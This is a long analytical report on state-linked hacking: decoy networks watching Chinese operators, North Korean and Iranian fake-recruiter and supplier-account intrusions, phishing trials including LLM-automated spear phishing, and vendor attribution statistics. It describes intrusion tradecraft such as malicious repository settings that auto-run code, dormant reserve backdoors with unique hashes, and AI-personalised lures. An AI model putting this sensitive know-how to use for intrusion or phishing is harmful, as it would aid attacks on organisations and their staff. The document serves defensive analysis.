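They then used WinRAR to search several drives for Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files modified after 1 May 2026 and pack them into an encrypted archive, which they uploaded with cURL to a server they controlled. The documents were fakes made by IBM. The upload command contained the username and password for the group's server, so the decoy captured those as well.

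Afterwards the operators forced a restart, as they did in the grid company. They came back, explored for another 13 minutes and did little else. On the third day they connected once more but took no action.

The choice of files only partly shows what ITG27's operators cared about. They took every recent office document, whatever its subject, presumably to read later. UNC6508, by contrast, sorted a medical university's email with nearly 150 search terms. An agency with a large shared drive might have lost a great deal to ITG27 in one afternoon.

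### People at the keyboard

IBM reasonably concludes that people did most of the work on the infected computers by hand. Malware can collect and send out information automatically, so activity alone doesn't prove that a person is present, but the mistakes in these incidents clearly show that someone was. The operators swapped two letters in the word "domain" in one instruction and in the abbreviation for a wireless network in another. When they first started Havencode, they gave it badly formatted instructions and corrected the mistake ten seconds later, whereas a script would have repeated the error every time or never made it.

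Everything the operators started themselves fell on weekdays between 8:00 and 18:00 in China's time zone. IBM excluded the malware's automatic activity, which would have blurred the pattern. Those hours are 5:30 to 15:30 in India, so the operators don't seem to have planned their day around Indian office hours. The schedule suggests a job rather than a hobby, but it is much weaker evidence of nationality.

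The evidence for the schedule is also weaker than it looks on a chart of events. The timelines cover only about six days of visits. The busiest hour was around 15:00 China time, which IBM attributes to both incidents starting at about that time, with a rush of exploration in the first minutes. If IBM's analysts opened the files, they partly created that peak. They could have tested the idea better by infecting a machine at midnight China time and seeing whether the operators waited until morning.

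### Whether the operators noticed the decoy

IBM doesn't discuss whether the operators realised they were being watched, but several things they did in the grid company could be signs of suspicion. They checked the settings of Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that records in detail what programs do on a computer. They also checked the access permissions on the archive that had started the infection, which is odd for an intruder to do. They did neither in the agency. The passwords they found didn't work, and they lost interest soon after trying them.

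All of this has innocent explanations. Many companies install Sysmon, and an intruder would want to know about it in a real network too. Browsers often hold old passwords. The forced restart may have been a habit rather than a hurried exit, because the operators also forced one in the agency and then went on exploring. Restarting would also have shown them whether their backdoor started again afterwards.

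The secrets they gave away are better evidence that they were fooled, at least at first. A group that suspected a trap would have been very unlikely to bring in a backdoor that no security company had described, or to type the password to its own server. The operators may have become suspicious later on the first day in the grid company, after they had already used Havencode, or they may have decided that a machine they believed was genuine had nothing more to offer. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

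The cargo thieves in Proofpoint's decoy were even less selective. They normally target trucking firms, but they kept their access for more than a month even though the decoy did not represent a transport company. They installed three remote access products, one of them four times. The researchers, not the thieves, ended the experiment, according to Help Net Security's *Cargo theft malware actor spent a month inside a decoy network*. The case shows that a decoy can hold an intruder's attention without perfectly matching their usual targets, but it is weak evidence of how careful a state-linked group would be, because criminals who infect many companies may not look closely at each one.

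### What the analysts chose and what the intruders chose

IBM built the decoy grid technology company and most likely opened ITG27's file there itself, so the incident is not evidence that the group is looking for industrial control vendors. It shows what the group did when it appeared to have got into one. IBM describes the decoy slightly inconsistently, as a company specialising in technology for grids in the introduction and as an "electric utility environment" in the conclusion. An intruder could reasonably treat the two differently, because a utility runs its own network, while a vendor may hold designs and passwords for many utilities' networks.

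Evidence about the group's choice of targets has to come from real victims. In The National's *Mustang Panda cyber campaign aims at India* (2026), Acronis says it identified two campaigns, one against India's hydropower sector and one against government bodies involved in cooperation agreements with Taiwan. Captain Awesome's security forum post, *Mustang Panda Uses Zoho WorkDrive as Command Channel in Indian Government Attacks*, adds that Acronis found active break-ins on Indian government networks, including on computers used by senior administrative staff. The group therefore probably wanted access to the Indian government and to hydropower organisations, but neither report mentions a company that makes control equipment.

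Acronis found that some of the malware on real machines passed commands and stolen data through Zoho WorkDrive, a cloud storage service popular in the Indian government. IBM doesn't report this in either of its decoys, but a decoy can show only what the operators of the file inside it choose to do.

Recorded Future's *China-Linked Group RedEcho Targets the Indian Power Sector Amid Heightened Border Tensions* (2021) used large-scale analysis of network traffic to find suspected intrusions at Indian power organisations by another China-linked group. Such traffic can help show which organisations a group chose, but it reveals much less about what the intruders typed or which programs they opened. Decoys are most useful for learning those details.

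IBM draws two broader conclusions that its study design doesn't support very well. One is that ITG27 adapted its behaviour to each organisation, browsing in the grid company and stealing documents from the agency. That is possible, but IBM had only one decoy of each kind. Different operators may have been on duty, or the same operators may have had different instructions that week. They might also have copied documents from the grid company if the passwords had worked and kept them interested. To tell these explanations apart, IBM would need several decoys of each kind, ideally with the same documents on them.

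IBM also counts the theft from the agency among the signs that the group is interested in regional energy. But the operators selected files by type and date, and would have taken a list of staff holidays as readily as a plan for a dam. The lure and Acronis's findings are better evidence of that interest. (IBM is more careful about sabotage, and says that the evidence fits espionage better.)

Proofpoint's decoy was more informative about motive. The computer did not belong to a transport company, yet the thieves searched its browser history for fuel card services and freight marketplaces. Nothing in the setting would have suggested those searches, so the gang must already have had that interest. IBM could similarly run ITG27's malware in a decoy unrelated to energy, such as an invented furniture company. If the operators still looked for information about hydropower or grids, that would be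 much stronger evidence of their motive than anything they did in a network made to look like a grid company's.

The two incidents are also not independent, since they involved the same version of Toneshell, the same server and possibly the same few people. They can't show how often the group steals documents or how long it usually stays. It may stay much longer in real networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mustang Panda Linked to Updated FDMTP Backdoor in Asia-Pacific Espionage Campaign* reports that the security company Darktrace saw activity on its customers' networks from September 2025 to April 2026, which it linked to Mustang Panda with only moderate confidence. A decoy that a group leaves within days would not capture what the group does in its third or fourth month, such as moving from an office computer to an engineer's.

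Two incidents are still enough to prove that a tool exists and show how intruders used it. Nobody outside the group is known to have seen Havencode before, and analysts would have learned less from the file alone, because the operators typed in its server's address each time they started it. The timings are also useful to defenders. IBM recommends raising an alarm when somebody queries a computer about its user, administrators and network in quick succession, which few employees ever do. In the grid company, an alarm at that point would have given security staff roughly half an hour before the operators could see the screen.

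## Fake recruiters and compromised suppliers

Alarms on office computers are little help against intrusions that begin elsewhere. Recruiters usually contact people privately, and many candidates would rather read a job offer at home than at work. Suppliers often have accounts on their customers' networks, and an intruder who signs in with a stolen account looks like the supplier. According to The Hacker News (2026), the main themes of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Threats to the defense industrial base*, published in February 2026, include North Korean and Iranian hackers who approach employees directly or exploit hiring, and the risk from breaches of manufacturers.

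Analysts learn about these slow methods mainly by following groups for years and connecting incidents that share malware, servers or habits.

### A false recruitment, step by step

Operation DreamJob is a long-running campaign by Lazarus, a hacking group that works for the North Korean government. TechRadar's *This North Korean recruitment scam was so convincing it even fooled Google* describes a wave of the campaign that the security company Check Point reported in August 2026.

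The hackers first invent an employer or use a real one's name. For an invented company, they create a website, a LinkedIn page and profiles of fake employees. In the 2026 wave, they used the names of Lockheed Martin, an American arms manufacturer, and Enveil, a data security company. The fake job postings got through Google's filters, and some of the hackers' websites appeared at the top of search results, so a candidate who looked up the employer might have landed on one of them.

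SC Media's *DPRK's Lazarus Group exploits Windows zero-day in backdoor campaign* reports that the first message comes by LinkedIn or other direct message. The supposed recruiter offers excellent pay and interesting projects, and a series of interviews may follow. ESET says Lazarus builds long relationships with high-value targets, while some other North Korean groups prefer quicker attacks. Someone who has already sat through several interviews is unlikely to withdraw because of an unusual file.

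In attacks on three European companies in 2025, hackers posing as recruiters sent candidates a job description and an altered copy of an open-source PDF reader, according to SecurityWeek. Opening the reader installed a remote access trojan called ScoringMathTea.

The altered reader in the 2026 wave was more selective. It checked each PDF for a hidden marker and, if it found one, loaded a new backdoor, Troy, directly into memory. It presumably opened other PDFs normally, so an analyst who had the program but not the job description might have seen nothing harmful.

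Troy let the hackers copy files to and from the machine and run commands on it. They also used a Windows flaw, which Microsoft fixed on 11 August, to get the highest level of access. Their commands passed through the hacked webmail servers and websites of other organisations, which made the traffic look less suspicious.

The hackers can use one victim to reach the next. Check Point found that they had broken into a Western European organisation and sent spear-phishing emails from it. People who already dealt with that organisation would have had little reason to doubt the emails.

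### Drone companies and an automation company

ESET's *APT Activity Report* (2026), published in October, says that Lazarus resumed targeting the drone sector between April and September, typically with recruitment lures. ESET thinks the attacks were probably motivated by the importance of drones in Ukraine, and that knowing how companies make them could help North Korea produce its own. This is a reasonable inference from the choice of targets, but it doesn't show what the hackers obtained. SecurityWeek reports that ESET suggested a slightly different motive for the 2025 attacks, which was to get information about weapons that European countries had sent to Ukraine. A drone manufacturer might hold both kinds of information.

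Drone makers don't normally supply control systems for power grids or factories, so they are only a related industry. The closest case to a control vendor is an earlier attack, in October 2023, on a British industrial automation company. ESET's *North Korean Lazarus group targets the drone sector in Europe* lists it among the earlier attacks in which ESET saw ScoringMathTea. The other victims were an Indian technology company, a Polish defence company and, in September 2025, an Italian aerospace company.

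The British company was probably a control vendor, although "industrial automation" can also mean robots or conveyor belts. ESET associates ScoringMathTea with DreamJob, so the backdoor is good evidence that Lazarus attacked the company. It is weaker evidence that a fake recruiter was involved, because Lazarus could have installed it after getting in another way.

### Coding tests for programmers

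ESET uses the name DeceptiveDevelopment for a North Korea-aligned group that has posed as recruiters to reach programmers. The names Contagious Interview and Famous Chollima appear to cover much the same activity. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) calls the group Void Dokkaebi and describes how its coding test works.

The candidate downloads a repository, a folder of code with a record of every change, and opens it in a program such as Visual Studio Code. A settings file in the folder makes the program run the hackers' code as soon as the folder opens, when the candidate may still be reading the test instructions. Programmers often have to open unfamiliar code in job interviews, so the request is not suspicious.

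The code installs a RAT, which keeps its access by altering applications that programmers use, including Visual Studio Code, the AI code editor Cursor and the chat program Discord. It fetches some of its components through a blockchain, a public ledger from which defenders can't easily remove anything.

The hackers then use the victim to reach other programmers. They add disguised code to the victim's own repositories and rewrite the record of changes to hide it. Anyone who later downloads and uses one of those repositories may be infected too, even if they never spoke to a recruiter. In March 2026, TrendAI found more than 750 infected repositories and 101 copies of the tool that rewrites the record. Some repositories belonged to organisations such as DataStax, a database company whose products developers use to build AI applications. An infected repository doesn't prove that the hackers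 entered the company's network.

ESET reported in October that DeceptiveDevelopment had moved from fake interviews to broader attacks on the software supply chain. The group steals programmers' credentials and uses them to insert malicious code into public and private repositories. The change was probably gradual, since the coding tests that TrendAI studied in March already spread this way. TrendAI suspects that several North Korean cells work independently with the same malware and have to fund themselves. If so, one cell may have become busier than another, rather than one team changing its method.

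A single programmer's account can be valuable to such a group. On 31 March 2026, another North Korean group took over the account of the lead maintainer of Axios, a JavaScript library, and published versions containing a remote access trojan (RAT). Programmers download Axios more than 100 million times a week. TrendAI detected the malicious versions over 100 times, in 21 countries.

Much of this activity is about money. The Hacker News' *Contagious Interview Campaign Compromises 30,000 Devices, Steals $10.71M in Crypto* (2026) gives a minimum figure for the theft, about $360 per device. Many victims probably lost no cryptocurrency. The hackers therefore seem to approach programmers in bulk, whereas DreamJob's operators choose people for what their employers know.

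### Few known cases among AI developers

Some of those 30,000 devices almost certainly belong to people who build AI systems, because they use the same editors and repositories as other programmers. But it is very hard to find a well-documented case of a fake recruiter targeting someone for their work on AI.

In the closest case, a group called NegativeGlimmer compromised an AI and robotics company, according to ESET's *APT Activity Report* (2026), which covers October 2025 to March 2026. ESET (2026) announced the report under a headline about China-aligned groups targeting AI robotics in South Korea. This was a state-linked break-in at an AI developer, but ESET lists it under Chinese espionage, separately from the North Korean recruitment campaigns.

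Hackers can also get hired as staff. North Korean IT workers apply for remote jobs under false identities, sometimes using face-swapping software in video interviews. In its email records, TrendAI found several job openings with more than one such applicant, and these applicants reached at least an online interview. An applicant who gets the job receives a legitimate account and doesn't need malware. TrendAI doesn't describe the employers as AI developers, but any company that hires programmers remotely could receive such applications.

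The small number of cases involving AI developers is only weak evidence that fake recruiters leave them alone. Real recruiters often contact AI developers, so a fake approach would be easy to disguise, and an employer might never learn of it.

### Why personal devices leave gaps

Kovacs writes that Google's February report stresses attacks through hiring processes, personal email and personal devices, often by methods that evade traditional security systems. A company's monitoring software usually runs only on the company's machines. If an engineer talks to a fake recruiter by phone and takes the coding test on a home laptop, the employer has no record of either.

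The first trace the employer sees might be a login, weeks later, with the engineer's correct password. Investigators could establish that someone had stolen the password without finding out how. The evidence would be on a laptop that they have no automatic right to examine and that the engineer may since have sold or wiped.

The engineer could tell their employer, but that would mean admitting to having looked for another job. The engineer may also not know that anything happened, because many real recruiters stop replying after a test, just as the fake one did.

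Published cases therefore probably over-represent candidates who opened the file on a work computer. Security companies also miss attacks on home laptops unless the owner is a customer.

In Help Net Security's *The defense industrial base is a prime target for cyber disruption*, Luke McNamara of Google explains why identity has become the new security boundary. A company can check who is signing in and from which device, even if it doesn't know what happened on that device before. For example, it can refuse logins from unknown computers. This works less well if employees routinely use their own laptops for work, because a hacker who controls one can act from an approved device.

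Kovacs reports that Google recommends greater visibility across personnel and suppliers. This is difficult with personnel because few people would want their employer to monitor their private email. Training staff to report suspicious recruiters is less intrusive, but it works only if they can do so without damaging their position at the company.

### Entry through a supplier's account

Hackers who come in through a supplier also start on computers the target doesn't own. The Hacker News' *Jade Sleet Linked to Indian IT Provider Breach* (2026) describes a group that entered an IT services provider through one engineer's MacBook, which contained two backdoors. ("Sleet" is Microsoft's label for North Korean groups.) The breach alone doesn't show that the hackers reached any of the provider's customers.

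UNC1549, a group that Google links to Iran, is a much better documented example. *Frontline Intelligence* (El-Banna, Lee and colleagues, 2025) draws on investigations by Google's subsidiary Mandiant since mid-2024. The victims were in aerospace, aviation and defence. Some intrusions began with emails about job opportunities, while in others the group used accounts it had stolen from suppliers and partners.

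Large companies often give contractors a virtual desktop, which runs on the company's servers and appears on the contractor's screen. The contractor can normally open only certain programs. UNC1549 signed in with a contractor's credentials, then escaped these restrictions and reached the underlying server or nearby parts of the network. The group therefore didn't have to attack a defence company's outer security directly. A small supplier may have much weaker security, yet its account works inside the larger company's network.

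The group then looked for accounts with more access. It read old messages in hacked mailboxes to learn what the company's password-reset requests looked like, and sent imitations to IT staff. It also took regular screenshots on the computers of people who handled sensitive data or had administrator access.

UNC1549 sometimes reset the password of a domain controller, a server that checks who may log in to a Windows network, in order to copy the network's scrambled passwords. The reset typically stopped the server from working properly and caused an outage. An IT department could easily mistake the outage for an ordinary fault, as the Polish heating plant did when its turbine stopped.

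### Backdoors held in reserve

UNC1549 also prepared for discovery by leaving extra backdoors that contacted the group's servers but otherwise stayed inactive for months. If a victim removed the malware in use, the group could activate one of these backdoors to get back in.

Reserve backdoors are hard to find because investigators usually follow logins, commands and copied files from one machine to the next, and an unused backdoor leaves few of these traces.

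Investigators also search the whole network for other copies of any malware they find, often using a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file changes. El-Banna and colleagues found that every tool UNC1549 installed after its initial break-in had a different hash. Even two copies of the same backdoor in the same network had different hashes, so searching for one copy's hash would miss the other.

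The group also hid many of its tools by side-loading them through genuine programs from companies such as Citrix, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which it sometimes installed for that purpose. Some of its backdoors had valid digital signatures, which can make security software more likely to trust them.

The backdoor's most obvious weakness is its contact with the group's servers, since repeated connections to one address may stand out in network records. UNC1549 made these connections less conspicuous by using Microsoft's cloud, along with web addresses that imitated the victim's industry. To find such a backdoor, a company needs network records that go back months, and it needs to keep watching after the clean-up appears complete.

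Duqu's malware deleted itself by default, which reduced the risk of discovery but could also leave its operators without access. UNC1549 made nearly the opposite choice, evidently because it cared more about getting back in. Mandiant could observe UNC1549's approach only at organisations that had noticed an intrusion and asked for help or shared evidence, so it can't show how many other networks still contain an inactive backdoor.

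### PYROXENE and recruiters for operations staff

Dragos, an OT security company, tracks a group it calls PYROXENE, which overlaps with UNC1549. Dragos' *PYROXENE* lists technical similarities between the two and reports that PYROXENE builds MINIBIKE, a backdoor that El-Banna and colleagues found UNC1549 using. In the Dragos presentation *Middle East Escalation*, Hoffman (2026) adds that PYROXENE used stolen credentials to enter Citrix and VMware systems, as UNC1549 did.

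The two names probably don't cover exactly the same activity. Dragos also lists overlaps with other Iranian groups, including APT35 (Charming Kitten). It dates PYROXENE to 2017, while SecurityWeek dates it to at least 2023. Dragos doesn't attribute groups to governments itself, but Hoffman cites an American government assessment that PYROXENE is aligned with the cyber command of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

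Dragos' *Launched* (2026), a summary of the company's annual review, says PYROXENE uses fake LinkedIn recruiters to target "people who work in operations" as part of multi-year supply chain campaigns. The group often talks to a target for a long time before it sends malware or tries to steal a password. It may be using the target's employer only to reach a larger organisation, such as one that runs industrial equipment.

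Hoffman's diagram of an attack starts with hacked supply chain websites that record details of visitors' computers. A fake recruiter then sends the target to a fake careers page, which supplies a document or installer containing a backdoor. The group steals credentials, moves further into the network, and uses the victim's email account to phish partners and suppliers.

These approaches target industrial suppliers in a broad sense, which might include companies that make aircraft parts or handle freight. The fake recruiters Hoffman describes claimed to work in aerospace. Hoffman also describes a different group, BAUXITE, that targeted control vendors, but it sent them threatening emails instead of job offers.

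PYROXENE sometimes gets access to networks from another group. Cyber Daily's *3 new OT threats came to the fore in 2025* (2026) quotes the annual review, in which Dragos finds with high confidence that PARISITE gave PYROXENE access to infrastructure networks in early 2024. PYROXENE then explored those networks and established "pathways towards an OT environment". Hoffman goes further and says the group moved into OT networks. Neither source describes it operating any equipment there.

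In June 2025, during the conflict between Israel and Iran, PYROXENE used data-wiping malware against Israeli targets. Dragos regards this as the group quickly activating access it already had.

Dragos recommends checking how contractors use their accounts, particularly on jump servers, the machines people go through to reach control equipment. Hoffman also advises putting a time limit on remote access. Stolen credentials for jump servers or VPNs (encrypted connections for remote users) were involved in 73 per cent of all incidents Dragos has handled. That figure includes employees' accounts, so it doesn't show how often hackers came in through a supplier.

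### Who the known victims were

| Group or campaign | Control vendors | AI developers | Related industries and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation DreamJob | Probably one, the British automation company | None identified | Drones, defence, aerospace, technology |
| DeceptiveDevelopment | None identified | Probably some individual programmers | Software and cryptocurrency |
| UNC1549 | None identified | None identified | Aerospace, aviation, defence |
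| PYROXENE | None identified | None identified | Transport, logistics, aerospace, defence, utilities, manufacturing |
| NegativeGlimmer | None identified | One AI and robotics company | Government organisations |

Some of the "none identified" entries may involve control vendors. UNC1549 stole accounts belonging to companies that El-Banna and colleagues describe only as vendors, service providers and partners, and a defence manufacturer's partners could well include the firm that maintains its production line. ESET found the North Korean group Andariel in a South Korean engineering company that appears to make equipment for handling liquid hydrogen and for the nuclear industry, but it is unclear whether the company also supplies the control systems for that equipment.

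## Experiments on tailored phishing and staff training

Reports of real campaigns seldom include the number of people who read a lure and ignored it. Researchers can find out by sending harmless phishing emails. The link leads to a page that records the click and often shows a notice that the email was a test.

### An experiment with volunteers, 2024

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) emailed 101 volunteers, who expected "targeted marketing emails". They recruited the volunteers mostly around universities, offering a $5 gift card, and randomly divided them into four groups of about 25.

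| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, adapted to mention a research seminar | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with a person making corrections | 56% |

The AI tool searched the web for each volunteer and wrote a message around what it found, such as a recent paper. The human experts sent everyone in their group the same email, which offered research work to students of any subject. This email did as well as the AI's individual messages, so the personal details may have mattered less than an attractive offer that suited the audience. One volunteer who clicked said they were looking for a job.

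With groups this small, the true rate behind a result of 54 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 73 per cent, so the experiment can't show that AI and human experts are equally good. It does show that both did far better than spam. The saving in labour is clearer. Researching a person and writing the email took about 34 minutes by hand, while the AI did both for about four cents. That saving matters much more to criminals who want to reach thousands of people than to a state-linked group with fewer than ten targets.

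The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same click rates. The emails came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that is weak by current standards.

### A larger test on university staff, 2026

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested 7,741 employees of a German university, TU Braunschweig. About 4 per cent of recipients clicked on generic emails, whether a person or an AI had written them. The rate was 10.0 per cent for emails that an AI had personalised from public web pages. A phishing researcher also wrote emails by hand to 100 people, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Of the 99 people who received the email, 24 clicked.

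The researchers conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. That probably overstates the effect, because most of the generic emails went to people with no public information online, who may differ from the rest. As a check, some people with public information also got generic emails, and their click rates ranged from 3.3 to 7.6 per cent. Measured against this group, personalisation seems to have somewhat less than doubled the click rate.

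People with the most public information clicked on 6.3 per cent of the personalised emails, about half the rate of the others. This is relevant to AI researchers, many of whom have long public records of papers and talks. Czybik and colleagues found that the AI's emails kept less of the specific detail when it had more material, but these people may also be more careful or get more invitations. They clicked on generic emails at rates of 5.3 and 5.6 per cent, so the AI's personalisation added very little.

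The overall rates may be lower than in a real attack, partly because the university had warned its staff about a phishing exercise a week before it began. The AI models were also small ones that ran on the researchers' own hardware, so the gap between the AI and the human writer may be much smaller with current models. The exercise bypassed the university's spam filter, which would raise the rates if the filter normally caught such messages, but it probably wouldn't have caught many, since it flagged only one of 3,949 when the researchers tested it.

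### Ratings and longer conversations

Some studies ask people to judge emails instead of sending the emails unannounced. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails based on social media more realistic than ordinary phishing examples. The more personal an email seemed, the less suspicious they found it. These ratings help explain why tailoring might work, but people evaluating emails for a study pay more attention to them than they would when busy.

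Tests that use single emails also poorly represent the methods of groups such as TA419, which start with a friendly exchange. The closest experiment, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), concerns romance scams. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with a human partner and an AI partner, both following the same instructions. They trusted the AI more and were significantly more likely to do what it asked, with a compliance rate of 46 per cent. Almost all correctly identified the AI, but only after the researchers told them that one partner was an AI. The study is small, and emotional relationships differ from professional ones, but the results suggest that a hacker could leave much of the trust-building conversation to an AI.

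### How much training helps

The most informative trial of staff training took place at UC San Diego Health. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. The organisation had randomly assigned them to five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw a training page. The page was either a text or an interactive exercise, and it either gave general advice or discussed the email the person had clicked on. In the fifth, the control group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

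Training lowered the average click rate by 1.7 percentage points, but the choice of lure mattered far more. A message about an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8 per cent of recipients, compared with 30.8 per cent for one about a change to the vacation policy. An organisation that sends lures that are easier to spot each month could therefore report a falling click rate even if its staff had learned nothing. By the end of the experiment, 56 per cent of the employees had clicked at least once.

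The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24 per cent of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19 per cent less likely to fail a later test than those who started one and gave up. The exercise may have taught them something, or careful people may be more likely to finish. Employees also had to take a general security course every year, but those who had taken it recently did no better than those who were overdue.

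Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found no significant benefit from training among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. The click rate was 10.5 per cent with training and 9.8 per cent without. However, the untrained group had only 462 people, too few to rule out a benefit as small as the one in San Diego, so the title slightly overstates the evidence. The difficulty of the lure again mattered more than training, with click rates of 7.0 per cent for easy lures and 15.0 per cent for hard ones. There was some sign that training helped with the hardest lures, which are the most relevant to spear phishing, but that comparison relies on even fewer untrained people.

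Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*. They followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies under a European holding company. Anyone who fell for a phishing test had to complete a short course before returning to work. The rate of unsafe actions fell from 8.5 per cent in January to about 4.2 per cent at the end of the year. Mandatory courses could well work better than training pages people can close, but the study had no untrained comparison group, and the lures changed over the year.

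Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70 per cent of people who failed once never failed again. Chance alone could produce a similar figure. Someone with the average failure rate of 5.1 per cent would have a 77 per cent chance of passing five more tests, even without learning anything.

### The chance that one of ten people clicks

A hacker who wants one account in a small field needs only one person to respond. Suppose that ten experts each receive one tailored email, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of clicking, as in Braunschweig. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

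The other rates from the same study give these results:

| Type of email | Chance that one person clicks | Chance that at least one of ten clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% | 34% |
| Personalised by AI, for people with the most public information | 6.3% | 48% |
| Personalised by AI, all recipients | 10.0% | 65% |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% | 94% |

Training does little to change this. If it lowered each person's chance of clicking from 10 to 8.3 per cent, the same reduction as in San Diego, the chance that at least one person clicks would fall only from 65 to 58 per cent.

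Colleagues probably don't respond independently, though, because they talk to each other. If three people read the email and ignore it, and one of them then warns the other seven, the hacker has effectively had only three attempts, with a 27 per cent chance of success. Tóth and colleagues spread the employees over 30 groups so that people in the same department were less likely to warn each other about a test. Rozema and Davis found that half of the people who reported an email did so within 21 minutes. For nine of the 17 lures they could compare, somebody reported the email before anybody clicked. A report helps only if the security team acts on it quickly, and experts at ten different institutions have no shared team to report to, although they may know each other and pass on warnings.

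The ten people's decisions are also linked because they all receive the same lure. Suppose half of all lures fool nobody and the other half fool 20 per cent of recipients. The average click rate is still 10 per cent, but a hacker who picks one of these lures at random and sends it to all ten people has only about a 45 per cent chance of at least one click. The hacker could avoid this problem by using a different story for each person, which takes little effort with AI.

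### Why a click is not a compromise

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 staff at a large research university between 2016 and 2020. People clicked on 12.47 per cent of the emails. In the campaigns that also tested whether they would enter a password, they entered one 2.99 per cent of the time. At that rate, the chance of getting at least one password from ten people is about 26 per cent. These emails were not tailored to individuals.

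A stolen password is useless if the account accepts only passkeys. If the link leads to malware, the victim may still have to open a file, and security software may block it. Some recorded clicks come from security programs that open links to check them. Ho and colleagues had to remove clicks that came from Microsoft's systems.

The click rate can also understate the danger. The fake CVs sent to energy companies in 2017 could expose a scrambled password as soon as somebody opened them. A group like TA419 first needs its target to reply, and none of these workplace trials measured how many people would reply to a stranger.

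### AI researchers and control engineers

None of these trials focused on AI researchers or control engineers. The volunteers in the 2024 experiment had signed up to receive emails, and many were presumably students, who find offers of research work unusually attractive. The hospital employees received messages on topics such as parking tickets and the dress code. Their click rates show how people react to workplace notices, but a spy posing as a foreign policy expert relies on a different kind of trust.

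The academics among the Braunschweig staff are probably the closest match for AI researchers, because they too get real invitations from strangers, which makes a fake one harder to recognise. AI researchers may know more about how phishing works, but it is far from certain that this protects them when a message concerns their own work. The low click rate among the most visible people in Braunschweig is mildly reassuring, but it applies to the AI-written emails. The study doesn't include a separate figure for how these people responded to the hand-written emails, which were much more successful.

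Tóth and colleagues' most successful lure looked like a notice from Jira, a program that technical teams use to track their work, and claimed that somebody had mentioned the recipient in a task. It fooled 36 per cent of recipients, while a fake delivery notice from DHL fooled nobody. But the researchers sent each of these lures to only one or two of their 30 groups, so both figures are imprecise. A control engineer might be just as quick to open a fault report that seemed to come from a customer's plant. Real intruders can also send such a message from a supplier's hacked account, or after weeks of fake job interviews. These trials tested neither method, and their click rates probably understate how often either would succeed.

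## What published counts and attributions can show

Security companies' annual reports draw on far more intrusions than any decoy or phishing trial. Each report's totals depend on who the company's customers are, what it counts as an intrusion, and how it decides which state was responsible, but journalists often quote the totals as if they covered all hacking.

### CrowdStrike's count for technology companies

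CrowdStrike (2026) announced on 9 June that China-linked groups were behind more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies in the year to 31 March 2026. According to TechInformed, CrowdStrike defines the technology sector as computer hardware, software, semiconductors, and IT services and consulting.

An AI laboratory presumably counts as a software company. Think tanks, universities and hospitals fall outside the sector, so the figure excludes nearly all the known targets of TA419 and UNC6508. Industrial control vendors are hard to classify because some could count as hardware makers and others as manufacturers.

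CrowdStrike also left out a North Korean group it calls FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, because the group's many operations would have skewed the data. The group gets people hired at technology companies under false identities. In a separate figure, CrowdStrike attributes 47 per cent of state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions against the sector to it. If both figures count the same kind of intrusion, including the group would put North Korea well ahead of China.

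| State | Published share | Share with FAMOUS CHOLLIMA included |
|---|---|---|
| China | 58.5% | 31% |
| North Korea | 22% | 59% |
| Iran | 14.6% | 8% |
| Russia | 4.9% | 3% |

The right-hand column gives FAMOUS CHOLLIMA 47 per cent and divides the other 53 in the published proportions, with rounding.

CrowdStrike believes the group's main motive is money, so leaving it out of a comparison of espionage makes sense. The Claims Journal headline *Chinese Hackers Pose Biggest Espionage Threat to Tech Firms, CrowdStrike Says* (2026) is therefore fair, but it doesn't mean that China was behind most state-linked break-ins at technology companies.

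The two figures may not count the same thing. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) defines an interactive intrusion as one in which the intruders establish themselves in the victim's network and work there by hand. CrowdStrike's announcement and blog post call the intrusions behind the 58 per cent "targeted" without defining the word, while its podcast page calls them "interactive". If the podcast page is right, an unsuccessful phishing email doesn't count. TA419's emails to AI policy experts would then add nothing to such a total, because nobody has confirmed that they led to a break-in.

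CrowdStrike gave these shares without the number of intrusions. The smallest total that would produce all four percentages is 41, with 24 intrusions by Chinese groups, nine by North Korean, six by Iranian and two by Russian groups. The real total may be much larger, but if it were 41, attributing three of the Chinese intrusions to another state would lower China's share to 51 per cent.

Criminals carried out 65 per cent of the hands-on intrusions against technology companies, so all states combined carried out at most 35 per cent.

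### AI as a motive

CrowdStrike's announcement is headlined "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build". In it, Adam Meyers, who leads the company's work on hacking groups, calls AI capabilities "the prize adversaries are after". The company is more cautious in its blog post on the same report, where it calls AI "likely a high-value target" for China, based on the Chinese government's aim of becoming self-sufficient in important technologies.

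The blog post gives three examples of Chinese activity against the sector, and none involves the theft of AI:

- SUNRISE PANDA went after mail systems in East and Southeast Asia, which may have given it access to government correspondence.
- WARP PANDA exploited software flaws at North American technology companies and kept its access.
- MURKY PANDA tried common passwords on many accounts, a method called password spraying, at more than 340 organisations in various sectors.

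CrowdStrike says that Chinese groups break into technology companies partly to reach those companies' customers. An intruder at a cloud provider may have no interest in the provider's own research.

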